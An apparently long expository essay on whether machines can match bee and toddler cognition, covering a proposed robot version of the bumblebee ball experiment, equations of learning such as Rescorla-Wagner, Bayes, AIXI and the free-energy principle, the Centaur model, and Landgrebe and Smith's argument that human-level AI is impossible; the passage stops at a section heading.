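Robots have to deal with things that ARC Prize deliberately left out, such as slippery objects, poor light and actions they cannot undo. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is impressive compared with 1970s robots that spent hours on a few blocks. But a factory can prepare a robot for the parts it will handle, so the figure is weak evidence of adaptation.

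Homes are a better test because they differ so much. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence sent robots controlled by its model π0.5 to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots did not always succeed, but after training in about 100 different places, the model did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes. This partly meets the variation standard, but it isn't evidence of lasting learning, because the model applied its earlier training to a new kitchen and retained nothing new afterwards.

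### Giving a robot the bumblebees' problem

A test of claim 1 should give a robot a short, known set of lessons and then a problem that none of those lessons solves. The bumblebee experiment, in which bees used a ball to reach a blue ring on the ceiling, has this design.

The robot would have to be able to see, walk, push a ball and climb onto it, but be too short to reach the ceiling from the floor. Engineers could train these general skills beforehand, since a worker bee can see, walk and climb before it enters the laboratory. But the training could not include any task in which moving an object helped the robot reach something. Once the lessons began, the engineers could not adjust the software or choose which robots to keep.

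A robot controlled by an ordinary language model would fail these conditions because the model's training text very probably includes accounts of Köhler's chimpanzees and their boxes. A recent model's training text may also include the bumblebee research. The robot could still take the test, but success would meet only the result standard.

The lessons would follow the bees' own:

1. The robot finds the blue ring on the floor and gets a reward signal for touching it.
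2. It finds the ball on top of the ring and has to push it off to get the reward.

The software would have no more of these encounters than the bees had. It could learn by changing its weights or by storing notes, since claim 1 doesn't depend on which.

The two-compartment version is best because the chance of a lucky guess is easy to calculate. The ring is on the ceiling above one of two pits, and a coin toss decides which. The robot sees where the ring is. The engineers then put the ball midway between the pits, where the robot can see neither the ring nor the pits. The robot has one trial, and the result is the first pit the ball enters. Taking the ball out and trying the other pit doesn't count, and neither does leaving it alone. This rule avoids the uncertainty about the seven bees that took indirect routes. *DiG-bench* similarly counts only first attempts by human players who have not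 seen the game before.

The engineers would record separately whether the robot then climbed up and touched the ring. A robot that put the ball in the right pit but then fell off the ball would have a problem with its legs, which is different from failing to work out the answer.

At least three control groups would be useful. One would learn about the ring with no exposure to the ball. Another, which the bee experiment lacked, would get used to the ball but earn no reward for moving it. The third would get both lessons but have no ring on the ceiling, to show how often robots push the ball into a pit for no reason.

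Guessing would be right at most half the time. Suppose that a robot that has learned what the bees learned would be right 75% of the time, close to the 23 out of 30 reported for the bees. The experiment needs enough trials to tell 75% from 50%. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of mistaking guessing for success and an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a true rate of 75%. The usual approximation, based on the normal curve, gives:

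n = (1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.75 × 0.25))² ÷ (0.75 − 0.5)² ≈ 22.5

On the normal curve, 5% of values lie above 1.645 and 80% lie below 0.842. Rounding up gives 23 trials. An exact calculation agrees well. With a pass mark of 16 correct out of 23, guessing robots would pass 4.7% of the time, and robots with a true rate of 75% would pass 80% of the time.

### Why 23 copies are not 23 robots

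Testing 23 robots that run copies of one trained network would not reliably measure the training method's success rate, because the copies would share whatever that one training run happened to produce. If half of all training runs gave a network that always picks the right pit and the other half gave one that guesses, the method's average success rate would be 75%. But 23 copies of one network would get either all 23 trials right or about 11 or 12, depending on which kind was copied, and neither result would be close to that average.

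Statisticians can express this as an effective sample size. If *r* is the correlation between the results of two copies, *n* copies are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent subjects. In this example, the variance between networks is 0.0625 and the total variance is 0.1875, so *r* is 1/3. Twenty-three copies are then worth 23 ÷ (1 + 22/3), or about 2.8 subjects. Even a million copies would be worth no more than three.

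Repeated trials with one network can show what that network does, provided it is reset before each trial. But to judge a method of learning, the engineers need 23 networks that began with different random weights and were taught separately. If full training is too expensive, they could start all 23 from one network that has the general skills and then teach each separately, but the conclusion would apply only to robots that start from that network. Experiments on bees have a milder version of this problem, because workers from one colony are related and grow up together.

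### How to read the results

If 16 or more of the 23 robots chose correctly and the control groups did not, that would be strong evidence against claim 1 as it applies to one of the most impressive things bees do. The robots would have combined two lessons in a new situation after about as much practice as the bees. The result would not show that they did so as accurately as bees, because with 17 correct out of 23, for instance, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 54% to 87%.

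If instead the robots without the ball lesson did just as well, their solution would have come from the general training or from something the engineers built in. The robot would still be useful, but the experiment would have found no sign that it learned from the lessons. If the robots without the lesson failed but those that had merely got used to the ball succeeded, familiarity would be enough, as Loukola suspects it is for bees. If both groups failed, Raihani's view that the animal needs to have earned food by moving the ball would look more plausible, at least for this robot.

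A score of 15 or less would be harder to interpret, because robots with a true success rate of 75% would score that low one time in five. A single failure should therefore lead to a larger experiment before anyone concludes that machines can't match a bee. Repeated failure would count against that method of training, but it would support claim 1 more generally only if quite different methods also failed.

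Engineers should then test the robots that passed with a block instead of a ball, a ring of another colour, and a choice between a solid ball and one that collapses under their weight. Bhambore's team wants to find out whether bees can recognise useless objects, so the last test might produce a result for robots before there is one for bees. A week later, after training the robots on an unrelated task, the engineers should put the ring back on the floor and check whether the robots still use it correctly.

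## What a theory of thought would have to contain

A robot could pass the ball test without anyone understanding how it, or the bee, solved the problem. Claim 2 is about that understanding. It holds that no equations describe the cognition of a bee or a toddler, and whether it is true depends on what the equations are supposed to cover:

- one process, such as learning which colour goes with sugar
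- an ideal reasoner, which makes the best possible use of whatever it has seen
- a real mind as a whole

Claim 2 is false for single processes. The equations for path integration are a counterexample, and psychologists have had equations for simple learning since at least the 1940s. It is also false for an ideal reasoner, because at least one complete definition exists. It is currently true for a whole mind, even a bee's.

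### What, how and in what hardware

A cash register shows why a single system can need several descriptions. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis* uses it to illustrate a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels:

1. The computational level is what the system works out, and why. For a cash register, this is addition, with rules such as that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items doesn't matter.
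2. The algorithmic level is the procedure. The register adds the right-hand digits first and carries when a sum exceeds 9.
3. The implementation level is the hardware, in this case wires and transistors.

A shopkeeper with an abacus matches the cash register only at the first level. In the bee, the home vector belongs to the first level, the eight running totals to the second, and the cells of the central complex to the third.

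Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that studying neurons alone will not explain perception, just as studying feathers alone will not explain flight. Understanding feathers requires some knowledge of aerodynamics. A complete wiring diagram of a bee would therefore refute claim 2 only in part, because it would not show what the circuits compute.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some advocates of neural networks as models of the mind think many aspects of human behaviour may have no functional explanation. If they are right, a theory of those aspects would consist of the network and its history of learning, and there would be no neat equation at the top level to find.

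### A bee's growing expectation of sugar

The best-known equation for learning is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, use a version with two steps:

error = reward − expectation

new expectation = old expectation + α × error

The learning rate, α, sets how far each surprise shifts the expectation. Suppose that a bee expects nothing from a blue ring, that a drink of sugar counts as 1, and that α is 0.3:

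- after the first visit: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30
- after the second: 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51
- after the third: 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.66

Each visit teaches the bee less than the one before, because the sugar surprises it less. After ten visits, the expectation is 0.97.

A second equation turns expectations into probabilities of choosing each option. For each option, it multiplies the expectation by a constant, β, raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power, and divides the result by the sum of the results for all the options. With β at 2.5, a bee that expects 0.66 from blue and nothing from yellow chooses blue about 84% of the time.

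The original rule also makes the surprising prediction that an expectation of food can fall even when food follows every time. When two signals appear together, the learner adds up its expectations from both. Suppose a light and a tone have each come to predict one pellet of food perfectly, and an experimenter then presents them together with a single pellet. The learner expects 2 pellets and gets 1, so the error is −1 and both expectations drop to 0.7. Experiments with rats found this drop. But the rule fails in some cases. For example, it treats a faded expectation as gone, whereas animals often start responding again after a rest.

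This rule doesn't fully explain what Bhambore's bees did. After training, a bee would have a high expectation of the blue ring and some expectation from pushing the ball, so the rule can explain why it approaches one and pushes the other. But the rule doesn't explain why the bee pushes the ball into the pit under the ring. A modeller could add "push the ball into that pit" to the list of options, but that action has never brought food, so its expectation would be zero, the same as for the other three pits. Under the rule, the bee would start to favour the right pit only after it had succeeded. And the idea of using the ball as a step, which is what needs explaining, would have come from the modeller.

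### What Bayes' rule and reinforcement learning take as given

Bayes' rule is an equation for changing one's mind. For a hypothesis *h* and some evidence *d*:

P(h given d) = P(d given h) × P(h) ÷ P(d)

The calculation of whether object B was a blicket used this rule, which applies equally well to recognising a face or diagnosing an illness.

But someone has to supply the list of hypotheses. The blicket calculation had four, all of which assumed that one blicket is enough to light the box. The possibility that the box needs two wasn't on the list, so in effect it had a probability of zero. Evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero, so no evidence could have made a learner with that list consider it. Four-year-olds do consider it, so they must have some way of producing hypotheses as well as weighing them.

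Reinforcement learning adds action and time. Its central equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value of a situation by the best thing one can do in it. If each action has a definite result:

value now = the largest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + γ × value of the next situation)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose drinking is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. Standing on the ball under the ring is then worth 1, since the bee can drink at once. Standing beside the ball when it is already in the right pit is worth 0.9, being ready to push it in from the pit's edge is worth 0.81, and finding it across the chamber is worth about 0.73. Value increases on the way to the ring, so the equation explains why moving a ball could be worth the effort even though moving it brings no food.

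There is also evidence that brains use something similar. In the 1990s, researchers found that the firing of dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys closely followed the prediction error. The neurons fired more after an unexpected reward and less when an expected one failed to arrive.

The bee can calculate those values only if it knows that a ball in the pit will work as a step. It could learn this by trying many actions many times, but it had only one trial, so it would need a world model that already contained the fact. The equation doesn't explain where such a model comes from, or who divided the scene into "ball", "pit" and "ring".

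### An ideal agent that nobody can run

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent called AIXI that needs no list of hypotheses, because it considers every computer program that could be generating what it sees. It works in four steps:

1. Take all possible programs, each of which is a hypothesis about how the world responds to actions.
2. Discard those that do not reproduce everything the agent has observed so far.
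3. Give each remaining program *q* a weight of 2 to the power of −L(q), where L(q) is its length in bits. A program of 20 bits counts eight times as much as one of 23, so simple explanations count for more.
4. Choose the plan *p* with the highest score:

score(p) = sum over all remaining q of 2^(−L(q)) × R(p, q)

R(p, q) is the total reward that the plan would earn, up to some fixed future time, if *q* were the true program. After each new observation, the agent starts again from step 2.

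This complete definition fits on a page and covers learning, prediction, exploration and planning in any world that a program can describe. Anyone who claims that general intelligence can't be defined has to address it.

But no computer can carry it out. Step 2 requires knowing which programs will produce the right output and which will run forever without doing so, and the halting problem proof rules out a general method for telling them apart. Hutter also defined a version that limits the programs' length and running time. With a length limit of 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. A machine that checked a trillion of them every second would need about 40 billion years to choose its first action.

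Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues later built an approximation of AIXI with a far narrower range of hypotheses, and it learned to play a simplified Pac-Man. The demonstration is useful, but most of the work was in choosing which hypotheses to leave out, and AIXI's definition doesn't help with that choice. AIXI belongs to Marr's computational level. It describes what a perfect learner would do but gives no procedure that a bee, a toddler or a data centre could follow.

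### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a single principle for everything that brains do, and perhaps everything that living things do. They act, on this view, to keep a quantity called variational free energy low:

F = sum over s of q(s) × ln( q(s) ÷ p(o, s) )

Here *o* is what the creature observes, *s* is a possible hidden cause of it, and q(s) is the creature's current belief in that cause. The term p(o, s) is the probability of that cause and that observation occurring together, according to the creature's internal model.

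Suppose that a bee's model gives an even chance that a flower holds sugar, and that 80% of flowers with sugar look blue but only 20% of those without. The bee sees blue. The model gives "blue and sugar" a probability of 0.4 and "blue and no sugar" 0.1. If the bee goes on believing that the chance of sugar is 50%, F is:

0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.92

If the bee changes its belief to 80%, F falls to 0.69, the lowest value any belief can give. Bayes' rule also gives 80%, so a creature that reduces F reasons approximately as Bayes' rule requires. It may be able to do this by small adjustments even when the exact calculation would be too long. The remaining 0.69 measures how surprising blue was under the model, and the bee can reduce such surprise in future only by acting so that it sees what its model leads it to expect.

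Critics object that a creature could then avoid all surprise by sitting in a dark, quiet room. Friston and his supporters answer that an animal's model includes being fed, warm and active, so starving in the dark would surprise it greatly.

This answers the objection, but it makes the principle compatible with whatever the bee does. If a bee leaves the nest, a modeller can assume that it expects to be among flowers, and if it stays in, that it expects to be at home. Either way the bee is keeping free energy low, so neither observation could count against the principle. Friston accepts that the principle can't be refuted and compares it to a general principle of physics, from which researchers derive particular models that they can test. That is reasonable, but it means that only those particular models can describe how a bee thinks, and each needs its own evidence.

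### Programs in place of equations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that thinking takes place in an internal language, whose symbols combine much as words do. Noah Goodman, Josh Tenenbaum and others developed a probabilistic version in which each hypothesis is a small program made from a stock of basic parts, and Bayes' rule determines how probable each program is given the evidence. A finite stock of parts can produce infinitely many hypotheses, so nobody has to list them in advance.

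The two rules for the blicket box show how this works. "Lights if there is a blicket" needs one part, and "lights if the number of blickets is at least two" needs about three: a count, a comparison and a number. If each extra part makes a rule ten times less probable before any evidence, the simpler rule starts out 100 times more probable. Suppose a child has two objects that she knows are blickets, and the box works properly 95% of the time. She tries each blicket alone, and the box stays dark both times. A dark box has a probability of 0.05 under the simpler rule and 0.95 under the other, so each trial shifts the odds by a factor of 19. Two trials shift them by a factor of 361, which makes the two-blicket rule about 3.6 times more probable than the simpler one. The learner at first thought the two-blicket rule improbable, but she never gave it a probability of zero, and she came to favour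 it as the evidence accumulated.

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published a model of this kind that treats a handwritten character as a program for drawing it. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, the model had to pick out another example from a set of 20 drawings. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people. The researchers had built into the model the idea that characters consist of pen strokes.

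It is hard to explain how a child would find the right rule in a language of thought. Ten basic parts can be strung together into up to a trillion rules of 12 parts each, far more than a child could try. It is also unclear how neurons would store these rules or run them as programs. A language of thought is at least plausible in a four-year-old, but there is little evidence of one in bees.

Programs aren't equations, but that distinction makes claim 2 less interesting. A program is just as exact as an equation, and a scientist can run it, see what it predicts and find out whether it is wrong. If minds follow procedures with steps and conditions, there is no reason to expect a tidy formula, and its absence would not be a gap in our knowledge.

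### A mathematical theory taking shape

The strongest recent case against claim 2 is *The Laws of Thought* (2026), by the Princeton psychologist and computer scientist Tom Griffiths. According to American Scientist's *Frameworks of the Mind* (2026), he identifies three mathematical frameworks that have driven progress: rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability theory. He argues that mathematical principles govern the mind as fundamentally as others govern gravity and motion.

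His most striking example is a law that the psychologist Roger Shepard published in 1987. An animal that has learned something about one object will apply it to similar objects, with a probability that falls roughly exponentially as they seem more different. If a bee is half as likely to try a slightly greener ring as a blue one, it should be a quarter as likely to try a ring two such steps away and an eighth as likely to try one three steps away. The pattern appears in humans, rats and pigeons. Shepard derived it from general assumptions about how useful properties cluster among similar things, so it should hold for any sensible learner, whatever its brain is made of.

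The podcast Brain Inspired describes Griffiths as arguing that "we are on the doorstep" of settling which mathematical principles underlie cognition. The examples support the more modest conclusion that researchers have been developing a mathematics of thought for more than eighty years, but its frameworks answer different questions. Probability theory deals with what to believe, symbols with how to put thoughts together, and networks with how a brain could learn either. A theory of a whole mind would also have to explain how the three work together, and accepting all of them doesn't provide that explanation.

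### Centaur and the difference between predicting and explaining

Another possibility is to skip the theory and fit one large network to human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from what came before it, and called the result Centaur. The training added only 0.15% more weights and took five days on one graphics chip.

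They tested Centaur on people whose data they had held back. It typically gave a probability of about 64% to what a person chose, compared with 57% for specialised psychological models, and it beat those models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices in experiments that differed from its training, such as a task it had been trained on but with a new story about magic carpets. Namazova and colleagues point out that the comparison puts the specialised models at a disadvantage, because researchers usually fit them to each person separately.

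Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone picks the left of two slot machines 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks the right one 45 times. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the program played by itself, it would stay with the left machine forever. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play such a game alone, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. They compared it with a simulated Rescorla-Wagner learner rather than with people, though people are known to switch.

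The two groups seem to disagree about another game. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing alone, scored about as well as people and explored about as much. Namazova and colleagues found that, unlike people, it did not explore more when it had more turns left. Both findings can be true, since a player can explore as much as people do overall but at different times.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions in four tasks with an order always to choose J. Centaur did not follow this order in its predictions, and it still predicted people's real choices better than the specialised models did. They conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues. The test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the text still included each person's earlier choices, and it is sensible to stop expecting J from someone who repeatedly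 chooses something else. A stronger result is that Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when it was given only the sequence of choices, without a description of the task, so it cannot have been relying on an understanding of the task there.

The main objection would stand even if Centaur passed every test. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, observe that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time. Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one if it were trained on data showing it. A theory explains why people forget, whereas Centaur's success shows only that forgetting follows a pattern. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* adds that other language models, given a description of one well-known task but not trained on it, sometimes fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

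Centaur has, however, helped researchers find theories. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between two products using four expert ratings. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted but this rule did not, and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They changed the rule to a weighted mixture of the two strategies, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did and which anyone could read.

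Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, automated the whole process. In each of 25 rounds, language models designed experiments on a similar kind of choice, Centaur stood in for the human subjects, and the worse of two competing theories was rewritten as a new program. The researchers then compared the surviving theories with real people's choices in ten other experiments. The best theory's predictions of the share of people choosing each product were off by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with 33 and 40 for the two textbook theories the process started from. Theories found by the same process using real people instead of Centaur were off by about 13.

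This is good evidence that a model can help people find explanations even if it explains nothing itself. The evidence covers one narrow kind of decision, close to what Centaur was trained on, and Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human subjects when experiments move further from its training data.

### Six requirements and how the candidates score

In 1990, Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, set out tests for a theory of the whole mind, such as that it should operate in real time, learn from its environment and be something a brain could do. The gaps in the candidates above suggest a shorter list:

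1. New hypotheses. The theory should explain where ideas such as "use the ball as a step" come from, and not only how a learner chooses between ideas it already has.
2. Relevance. A bee in the chamber could notice 30 facts, from the colour of the floor to the height of the ball. There are 4,060 ways to combine three of them, and very few matter. Philosophers discuss this under the name of the frame problem.
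3. Limits of time and memory. A real mind has to decide before the food is gone. Resource-rational analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* describes, tries to meet this requirement by asking which procedure would be best for a mind with limited resources.
4. Development. Toddlers of 24 months made inferences about blickets that those of 19 months did not, and a theory of the finished mind would leave that change unexplained.
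5. A link to neural mechanism. The theory should say which parts of a brain do the work, so that recordings from neurons could contradict it.
6. Risky predictions. It should rule out things that might have happened. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports a similar demand by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who think the evidence that image-recognition networks see as people do is remarkably weak because few tests could have exposed a difference.

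Popov (2023) would go further and accept a theory of memory only if it precisely predicted what each individual would do in any new memory task. That seems too strict, because a theory could correctly predict and explain the odds of each choice without predicting which one a person will make.

| Candidate | New hypotheses | Relevance | Time and memory | Development | Neural link | Risky predictions |
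|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner rule | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bayes' rule | No | No | No | No | In part | In part |
| Reinforcement learning | No | No | In part | No | Yes | In part |
| AIXI | Yes | In part | No | No | No | No |
| Free-energy principle | No | No | In part | No | In part | No |
| Probabilistic language of thought | In part | No | In part | In part | No | In part |
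| Centaur | No | No | No | No | No | In part |

Some of these scores are debatable. AIXI gets "in part" for relevance because it would always act on the facts that matter, but only after considering all the others. The language of thought gets "in part" for development because a model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues learned to count in stages like those of children. It learned "one", then "two", then "three", and then, suddenly, how counting works in general.

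A critic could reasonably cite the "relevance" column, where no candidate gets a "yes", in support of claim 2. The rest of the table supports the claim less, since at least one candidate at least partly meets each of the other requirements. Combining these partial answers is a separate problem. For example, the candidates with the best links to neurons do not address new hypotheses.

### Whether theory has to come first

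Claim 3 is that nobody can build what they cannot describe in equations. The computer scientist Peter Kassan made a version of this argument in *Skeptic* about fifty years after the Dartmouth proposal. He wrote that neuroscience had no unifying theory, so "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." Assuming one line of code for each synapse, he estimated that a program to simulate the human cortex would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, and he put the chance of finishing it at effectively zero.

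Kassan's arithmetic was right, but it assumed that people would have to write every line, and nobody wrote GPT-3's 175 billion weights by hand. He also discussed a famous pair of sentences in which a committee denies a group a parade permit, either because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. He argued that a program could not work out who "they" refers to without potentially unlimited knowledge of the world. Since about 2019, language models have interpreted most such sentences correctly. They pick out the relevant facts in these cases, though nobody has the theory of relevance that is missing from the table.

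Older technologies also worked before there was a theory to explain them. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* notes that people cooked with fire long before anyone understood combustion, and that the Wright brothers tested shapes in a makeshift wind tunnel and flew before anyone had worked out the detailed physics of flight. Steam engines were in use for about a century before Carnot's theory.

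These builders did know something, though. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 relied on the pressure of the atmosphere, which scientists had demonstrated in the previous century. The Wrights had an equation for lift:

lift = k × wing area × speed² × a number that depends on the wing's shape

Their gliders produced less lift than the equation predicted, so they measured the shape number themselves and concluded that the accepted value of *k* was much too high. They had an equation for one process, with constants they had to find by experiment, but no full explanation of why wings lift, and cognitive science is now in roughly the same position.

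The article in The Conversation uses the same history to argue that a simulated brain won't think, just as a simulated aeroplane never leaves the ground. It says engineers should build artificial brain tissue instead. Whether this follows depends on what thinking produces, because a simulated calculator does give correct sums. Finding the way home is more like arithmetic in this respect, since the program in Ou's drone brought a real drone back.

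The best reply in defence of claim 3 is that flight was easy to recognise, because anyone on the beach could see whether the machine was in the air. Thinking has no such obvious sign. A chatbot can sound thoughtful for reasons that have little to do with thought, so builders without a theory may not know when they have succeeded. Some inventions also needed theory first, such as the atomic bomb, which nobody would have discovered by trial and error.

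The first part of this reply applies much more to "thought" in general than to the abilities in claim 1. We can see whether a robot put the ball in the right pit as easily as whether an aeroplane flew. The comparison with the bomb is weaker still, because evolution produced bees and toddlers without any theory, by keeping what worked. That took hundreds of millions of years, so it shows only that a theory is not strictly necessary, not that engineers can manage without one in a reasonable time. But training a network is also a way of keeping what works.

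Without a theory, builders cannot tell how much better they could do. Carnot's research led to a formula for the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work, which is 1 minus the colder temperature divided by the hotter one, both measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, this is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Newcomen's engines converted less than 1%, and their builders could not have known how much improvement was possible. There is no equivalent formula for learning skills such as language. When a network fails to learn to talk from a toddler's 30 million words, nobody can calculate whether it needed slightly more words or a much better method.

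## Whether the gap can be proved permanent

Carnot's formula sets a proven limit on the efficiency of heat engines, so there is no point in trying to build one that exceeds it. Landgrebe and Smith believe they have found a similar limit for artificial minds, and they compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine. If they are right, the claim that AI will never reach human level does not depend on what current software can do.

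Many critics make a weaker claim than that the gap is permanent. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues only that present neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence. One of his examples is AlphaStar, a program that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. At first it could play only one of the game's three races and could not adapt to unfamiliar maps, which even weak human players do easily. This is evidence against one design, and a better design could overcome the problem, so proving the gap permanent would take a stronger argument.

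### From complex systems to "never"

Slightly simplified, Landgrebe and Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI needs technology with an intelligence at least comparable to a person's.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system in software requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this sort for a complex system.
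5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So human-level AI is impossible.

The 2025 second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book keeps the same core argument, according to the publisher. The argument's conclusion follows from its premises. If the premises were all true, they would rule out human-level intelligence in software of any design, which is a stronger conclusion than claim 4.

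The fourth premise is the most important. Landgrebe and Smith don't deny that scientists can model the brain in some sense. They mean that no model can be good enough to build the system from, or to reproduce its behaviour as accurately as the task requires. They identify seven properties that make a system complex, which Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, summarises:

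- The parts of the system, and even the types of parts, change over time.
- Different parts interact in different ways, and their roles can change.
- Several of the basic forces of physics act in it together.
- Averages over its possible states do not reveal the course it will take (it is "non-ergodic").
- A supply of energy from outside keeps it from settling down.
- The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting.
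- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

Living things generally have all seven. Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems" such as computers, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations and rules.

Rapaport objects that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. Under that definition, calling the brain complex would assume what they need to prove. The list of properties avoids this problem, but they still have to show that a system with these properties cannot be modelled well enough. They try to do this by arguing that each known kind of model fails.

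### A short equation that defeats prediction

Chaos is the easiest of the seven properties to demonstrate. The logistic map is an equation that can serve as a crude model of an insect population. If *x* is this year's population as a share of the largest possible one, next year's is:

next *x* = 4 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Suppose that the population really starts at 0.2, but a biologist measures it as 0.2001:

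| Year | Real population | Biologist's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2000 | 0.2001 |
| 2 | 0.9216 | 0.9213 |
| 4 | 0.8219 | 0.8235 |
| 6 | 0.9708 | 0.9734 |
| 8 | 0.4020 | 0.3708 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.2492 |
| 12 | 0.9999 | 0.7533 |
| 13 | 0.0002 | 0.7434 |

The prediction is excellent for six years. By year 13, the biologist expects the population to be at about three-quarters of its maximum, but it has almost died out. The error doubles each year on average, so measuring the starting population a thousand times more accurately would keep the prediction useful for only about ten more years.

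The biologist had exactly the right equation and still couldn't predict the population in year 13, so a correct theory of a system does not guarantee good predictions. But a computer can still behave like a chaotic system. From almost any starting value, the equation gives a population below 0.1 in about 20% of years and above 0.9 in another 20%. Over the long run, the biologist's simulation therefore has booms and crashes in the same proportions as the real population.

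Landgrebe and Smith hold that any one of the seven properties makes a system complex. By that test, a one-line program that behaves chaotically is a complex system. They could reply that the program is still a logic system and only produces output that looks chaotic. In that case, logic systems can produce chaotic behaviour, and the argument has to rely on the other six properties.

### Predicting one bee and building another

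Predicting whether a particular bee will turn left at the next flower might require knowing the state of thousands of its neurons, how hungry it is and when the next gust of wind will come. A tiny error in any of these could change the prediction. To behave as bees do, a machine has to turn towards good flowers about as often as they do and learn from its mistakes about as fast, but it doesn't need to match that particular bee's next turn.

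Simon, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, uses the same distinction against what he calls the emulation argument, one of two arguments he finds in Landgrebe and Smith's work. In his version, it goes:

- Some complex systems are impossible to model well enough on a computer.
- Our brains are systems of this kind.
- If nobody can model our brains well enough, nobody can emulate them in software accurately enough.
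- If nobody can emulate them accurately enough, they are not computers.

He accepts the first two premises for the sake of argument but finds "accurately enough" ambiguous. Nobody can predict days ahead exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a typical hurricane. If "accurately enough" means copying every choice that one person will make, the emulation may well be impossible, but this doesn't show that the person's brain is not a computer. If it means producing a typical example of human-level intelligence, the failure to predict one brain doesn't show that a computer can't do so.

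Simon adds that artificial neural networks are just as hard to copy for anyone who doesn't know their exact weights. One slightly stronger connection could change a few decisions and eventually lead to quite different behaviour. So being unpredictable from the outside does not distinguish brains from software.

He also compares human-level AI to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler. It could not reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer, but people still made music with it. A machine might likewise differ from people in noticeable ways and still be intelligent.

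This is the best objection to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Their best defence is that the logistic map is too easy an example, because its long-run proportions are stable. If a brain is non-ergodic, there may be no stable pattern of typical behaviour for a program to reproduce. That is a fair point about the equation, but to rule out a machine bee, they would have to show that bees' behaviour is too irregular for any program to match. Experiments find a good deal of regularity in that behaviour, for example in how quickly bees learn which colour brings sugar.

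In their reply to Simon, the two accept that a logic system can imitate some of a complex system's output, but say this doesn't make it a complex system. They are right that it doesn't, but this matters only under the mechanism standard, which claim 1 doesn't require.

### Coping with a world nobody can model

The other argument Simon reconstructs is about the world around us rather than the brain. No computer can model complex systems such as the weather, markets and other people well enough, but we cope with them. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling them that well. The conclusion is that our brains are not computers.

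Simon replies that we don't cope, if "cope" means doing as well as someone with accurate models would. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market, and voters sometimes elect con men. If coping only means getting by like this, a computer could do it with rules of thumb and no accurate model of the world.

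Landgrebe and Smith reply that this argument isn't from their book and agree that it has a flaw. Simon traces it to an article they published in 2021. If its premises held, the argument would show that brains aren't computers, but not that computers can never do what brains do. The disputed premise is that a computer can cope only by modelling complex systems well.

Simon thinks intelligence is computational, and he finds it hard to name an intellectual ability that computation could not support at least as well as any alternative yet described. For example, neural networks can approximate any continuous function. Simon considers this a remarkable achievement, though Landgrebe and Smith sometimes make it sound like a limitation. But a network that could in principle represent an ability may never learn it. Simon concludes only that human-level AI remains possible as far as these arguments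 go.

### Two meanings of "cannot"

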